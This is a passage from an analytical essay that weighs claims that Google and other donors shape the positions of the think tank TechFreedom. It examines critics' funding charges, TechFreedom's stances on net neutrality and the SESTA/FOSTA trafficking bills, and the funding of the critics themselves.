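The project wrote about TechFreedom again in February 2023. *Google Activates D.C. Influence Machine for Pivotal Supreme Court Case* listed it among the Google-funded groups that had "led the charge" against a bill on online sex trafficking, and said Google opposed the bill.

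InfluenceWatch's source for Google's list is a June 2021 Gizmodo article about antitrust, *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks Asking Congress to Reconsider*. Thirteen groups, including TechFreedom, had sent a letter asking the House Judiciary Committee to reject two bills aimed at the largest platforms. One would have stopped the platforms from favouring their own products, and the other from owning businesses that compete with the smaller firms that rely on the platforms. Gizmodo overstated the funding ties when it wrote that the companies facing these rules were funding every group that signed. In the same article, it acknowledged that one signatory, Americans for Prosperity, had no outright ties to the companies, and it traced another's money to the cable and wireless trade associations. For TechFreedom, Gizmodo relied on Google's own list. NetChoice also signed the letter, a year before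 its first known grant to TechFreedom.

On the right, Bokhari's Breitbart article *Conservatives Funded by Big Tech Scramble to Defend Industry from Congress* (2020) included TechFreedom among "Silicon Valley's paid defenders". Bokhari objected to a tweet in which TechFreedom argued that government cannot force platforms to carry more speech or less, and he called Section 230 a government handout rather than a free-market invention. His evidence for the funding was Google's list, so TechFreedom must have been on it by November 2020, earlier than the Gizmodo article shows. He added that TechFreedom took part in Google's public policy fellowship programme.

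The American Principles Project, a socially conservative think tank, makes a similar charge against Google-funded groups in general. ProMarket reported that its policy director, Jon Schweppe, told Republican lawmakers in 2021 that meeting a group that received notable sums from Google was no different from meeting Google's own policy staff. The think tank then released a browser extension that labels tweets from people at groups funded by technology companies.

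### Three different claims

These critics often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that donors buy positions, that donors amplify groups that already agree with them, and that undisclosed funding misleads audiences.

Schweppe came close to claiming that donors buy positions when he wrote that many Google-funded groups' agendas would be "wholly compromised". Good evidence for that claim would be a think tank changing its view after a grant, or dropping a subject after a donor complained. The best-known possible example is New America, a left-leaning think tank that had received millions of dollars from Google and its then chairman, Eric Schmidt. In 2017 it dismissed Barry Lynn, who ran its programme on monopolies, after his views reportedly displeased its donors (Hackett, 2017, *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader*).

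New America said it dismissed Lynn because he had failed to meet its standards of openness and collegiality. Twenty-five current and former fellows criticised how it had handled the matter but wrote that they had never experienced donor pressure on their own work, according to Santa Clara University. Outsiders could not agree on what had happened, even though the case involved a named scholar, a named donor and a dismissal. No comparable episode at TechFreedom has come to light.

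The more modest claim is about amplification: a donor can pay for groups that already agree with it to be heard more often, without changing anyone's mind. In *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* (2021), the Tech Transparency Project wrote that such groups "often serve to amplify the tech giants' views". It counted at least 771 organisations that Google, Facebook or Amazon had disclosed funding since 2015. The number Google funded rose sharply in 2018, to nearly double Facebook's, while Google faced a new privacy law in California and the federal trafficking bill. The timing is consistent with the claim but is weak evidence about any one recipient, and Google also funds some groups that argue against it.

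The claim that undisclosed funding misleads audiences is the easiest of the three to substantiate, because TechFreedom's website names no donors. It could be true even if TechFreedom believed everything it published. A persistent reader can find Google's link to TechFreedom on Google's own list, but cannot trace most of TechFreedom's other large donors this way. The antitrust letter did not tell Congress who funded its signatories. Google has benefited from similar omissions. In 2023 its general counsel cited a "broad cross-section" of support for Section 230 without mentioning that Google was paying many of the supporters.

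### TechFreedom's defence

TechFreedom's only known direct answer to the charge is Ari Cohn's statement to The Intercept that nobody can buy its opinions. Any broader defence has to be inferred from its published principles and its record. Its "About" page argues that technological change brings real problems but that they have no "tidy, top-down" solutions, and that policymakers should mostly leave them to trial and error. A group that believed this would oppose much regulation of Google whether or not Google funded it.

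Szóka held such views before he founded TechFreedom. *What Unites Advocates of Speech Controls & Privacy Regulation* (Thierer and Szóka 2009) linked two kinds of regulation that internet companies also tend to resist. Thierer and Szóka published it at the Progress and Freedom Foundation in August 2009 and promoted it on a blog whose motto was "Keeping politicians' hands off the Net". The paper predates any grant to TechFreedom, but industry was already supporting Szóka's work. Digital media and communications companies helped to fund the foundation, and the Tech Transparency Project counts Google among the foundation's donors at the time.

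Other free-market groups defend themselves in the same way. The Heritage Foundation, for example, told Axios that its opposition to government overreach "long predates the existence of the tech industry as we know it today", in a response added to *Big Tech marshals a right-leaning army of allies for antitrust fight*. This is a good response to the claim that donors buy positions, but not to the claim that they amplify existing ones, since a company looking for reliable allies would naturally choose groups that have long agreed with it.

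TechFreedom also has a reply to Bokhari's complaint that Section 230 is a special privilege: a website that can be punished for what it knows about its users' posts has a reason not to review them. In a 2018 statement on the trafficking bill, TechFreedom called this the "Moderator's Dilemma" and said that Congress had passed Section 230 to solve it. The argument may be wrong, but it does not depend on sympathy for large companies, and civil liberties groups with no general objection to regulating business make similar arguments.

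TechFreedom's principles and Google's interests support the same position on Section 230, so that position alone doesn't show which matters more. Disputes in which TechFreedom's possible donors wanted different things are better evidence.

### Net neutrality

In February 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted strict net neutrality rules. To do so it reclassified broadband providers as common carriers under Title II, the part of US communications law that covers telephone companies. Cable and telephone companies sued. TechFreedom asked to join the case as a party on their side, rather than only file an amicus brief, along with a cloud computing company and five internet entrepreneurs. In its announcement, TechFreedom objected in particular to the ban on paid prioritisation, under which a service pays a broadband provider for faster or more reliable delivery. Szóka argued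 that video calls and other delay-sensitive services would suffer without paid prioritisation.

The large internet companies took the other side. Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had signed a letter to the FCC defending net neutrality, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. In September 2015 the Internet Association, a trade group that included all of these companies except Microsoft, filed a brief supporting the FCC. The association argued that the order was necessary and that the FCC had used its authority properly (Internet Association, 2015). It had not previously endorsed the FCC's legal approach, according to the Benton Institute's *Web companies are fighting in court for the FCC’s net neutrality rules*.

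Szóka had been campaigning against that approach for at least a year. In September 2014 he claimed that Google and Facebook had stayed off the "Title II bandwagon, because they know better" (quoted in Morrongiello, 2014, *Free-Market Groups Mount Campaign to Stop ‘Government Takeover of the Internet’*). Their trade association later backed Title II, but TechFreedom still opposed it. In its own brief, TechFreedom called net neutrality "a red herring" and attacked what it saw as the FCC's "claim of unprecedented power", according to its summary. In April 2021 TechFreedom (2021) supported the American Cable Association and others in their challenge to California's net neutrality law. By then Google was publicly listing TechFreedom as a recipient of its funding.

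The 2015 case is the best available evidence that TechFreedom does not simply follow Google. It also contradicts the Tech Transparency Project's remark that TechFreedom had backed Google's agenda for a decade, because it falls in the middle of that decade. However, TechFreedom warned that the FCC might eventually extend Title II to websites and apps, which Google would also have had good reason to fear. TechFreedom could therefore have been protecting Google's longer-term interests while opposing Google's trade association.

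The case does much less to show that TechFreedom is independent of donors in general, because the cable and telephone companies wanted the same outcome. TechFreedom signed a joint brief in the case with NCTA, AT&T and the wireless industry's association, CTIA. The brief appears under the name of USTelecom, another trade association. Such associations do pay think tanks. Sludge's *Net Neutrality* (2018) reports, based on tax records, that NCTA and CTIA gave at least $110,000 to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance between 2012 and 2016.

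A HuffPost contributor told readers to distrust opponents of Title II who did not disclose money from telephone and cable companies. The contributor used a TechFreedom letter as an example but gave no evidence that these companies had paid TechFreedom. The only known grant to TechFreedom from the cable industry, $50,000 from NCTA, came seven years after the 2015 case. Most of TechFreedom's 2015 donors remain unknown, so it could have had cable money, Google money, both or neither that year.

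### The anti-trafficking bill

The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA), a 2017 Senate bill, would have narrowed Section 230 so that state prosecutors and victims could take websites to court over sex trafficking. TechFreedom and the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, led a coalition letter urging the Senate to be cautious. The internet companies agreed with them at first. In September, the Internet Association's general counsel told a Senate committee that the bill could lead websites to monitor less, according to Next TV's *Computer Cos. to Hill*.

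In early November the association dropped its opposition and endorsed a compromise version. The Benton Institute's *Major tech-industry group drops opposition to sex trafficking bill* noted that this came days after Congress had questioned the companies harshly about propaganda advertisements bought by Russians. Other groups remained opposed, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, R Street and Engine, which represents start-ups. In a letter of 7 November, published in CDT (2017), they warned that the compromise would still lead to censorship. TechFreedom did not sign the letter, but it continued to oppose SESTA.

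The dispute peaked in 2018, when the House prepared to merge SESTA into its own bill, FOSTA. TechFreedom preferred the House bill because it targeted websites that intentionally promote trafficking. The Internet Association also had no objection to that bill, and its *Statement In Support Of Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex* (2017) had endorsed an amended version in December 2017. But the association also supported SESTA, which TechFreedom called "half-baked".

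On the day of the House vote, TechFreedom and Engine issued a joint statement arguing that small companies would be burdened most. Large ones, they wrote, might calculate that they could manage the legal risks, "or even that SESTA will protect them from competition from smaller upstarts". This is the closest TechFreedom is known to have come to criticising a donor. The description fitted Google, a member of the Internet Association, though the statement named no company and only suggested a possible motive.

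The Tech Transparency Project's account of this episode is therefore incomplete. It describes a bill that Google opposed but omits that Google's trade association dropped its opposition months before the final votes. After November 2017, TechFreedom was arguing against the industry's public position.

It is harder to judge whether TechFreedom was also arguing against the industry's interests. Techdirt's *How The Internet Association's Support For SESTA Just Hurt Facebook* called the association's decision to support the bill "truly bizarre" and predicted that the bill would damage all its members. If so, the companies may have backed SESTA to placate Congress while hoping that others would stop it. When the Senate passed the final bill, the association's *Statement On The Senate Passage Of FOSTA* still described Section 230 as "the key tool" for companies that police their own sites. Engine,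 R Street and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which the Tech Transparency Project also describes as Google-funded, may have opposed the compromise out of conviction, or Google may have been content to let them do so. No public evidence shows that Google encouraged TechFreedom or any of the others.

The table compares these cases with two in which TechFreedom and the internet companies were on the same side throughout.

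| Issue | TechFreedom | Large internet companies | Does it separate conviction from funding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC's net neutrality order, 2015 | Against | For, through the Internet Association | From Google's interests, largely; from cable companies' interests, no |
| SESTA after November 2017 | Against | For in public, though it may have harmed them | Partly |
| House antitrust bills, 2021 | Against | Likely to lose from them | No |
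| Texas and Florida social media laws | Against | Against, through NetChoice | No |

### The critics' own funding

The Tech Transparency Project began in 2016 as the Google Transparency Project, when Oracle was fighting Google in court over intellectual property. *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group* (Roberts, 2016) quotes an Oracle executive, Ken Glueck, confirming that the company was "absolutely a contributor (one of many)" to the project. The Campaign for Accountability, which runs the project, declined to name the other contributors. The project now says it takes no donations from companies.

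Its parent, the Campaign for Accountability, relies on a few large donors, much as TechFreedom does. In 2020 five donors supplied about 75% of its revenue, and Pixel Envy could identify only three of them with any confidence. The Campaign also received office space worth $62,500 from the Open Markets Institute, which grew out of the programme Lynn had run at New America.

Oracle's money is a good reason to ask why the project chose Google as its first target. Pixel Envy found that the project had not investigated Oracle or Microsoft, even after it widened its scope to other companies. Donors' interests may also affect how the project interprets its findings, for example when it describes Google's allies as an "influence machine". But those interests cannot change the underlying records, and anyone can check that Google's list includes TechFreedom.

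The project's own classifications deserve more caution. Pixel Envy mentions inaccuracies in the project's database of academics supposedly funded by Google. In *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*, Google complained that the group attributed work to Google if it was supported by any organisation Google had joined or donated to. That objection does not apply to Google's direct support for TechFreedom, which Google discloses.

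The American Principles Project has been more open about its funding, at least in outline. Schweppe told ProMarket that individuals and foundations had provided more than 99% of its funding in 2020, and that it had received no corporate money in 2021 as of August but was willing to accept some. He is a registered lobbyist and was lobbying for the House antitrust bills that TechFreedom opposed. He said the browser extension was not meant to accuse anyone of being a "shill", and that it was fair to ask about his group's funding too.
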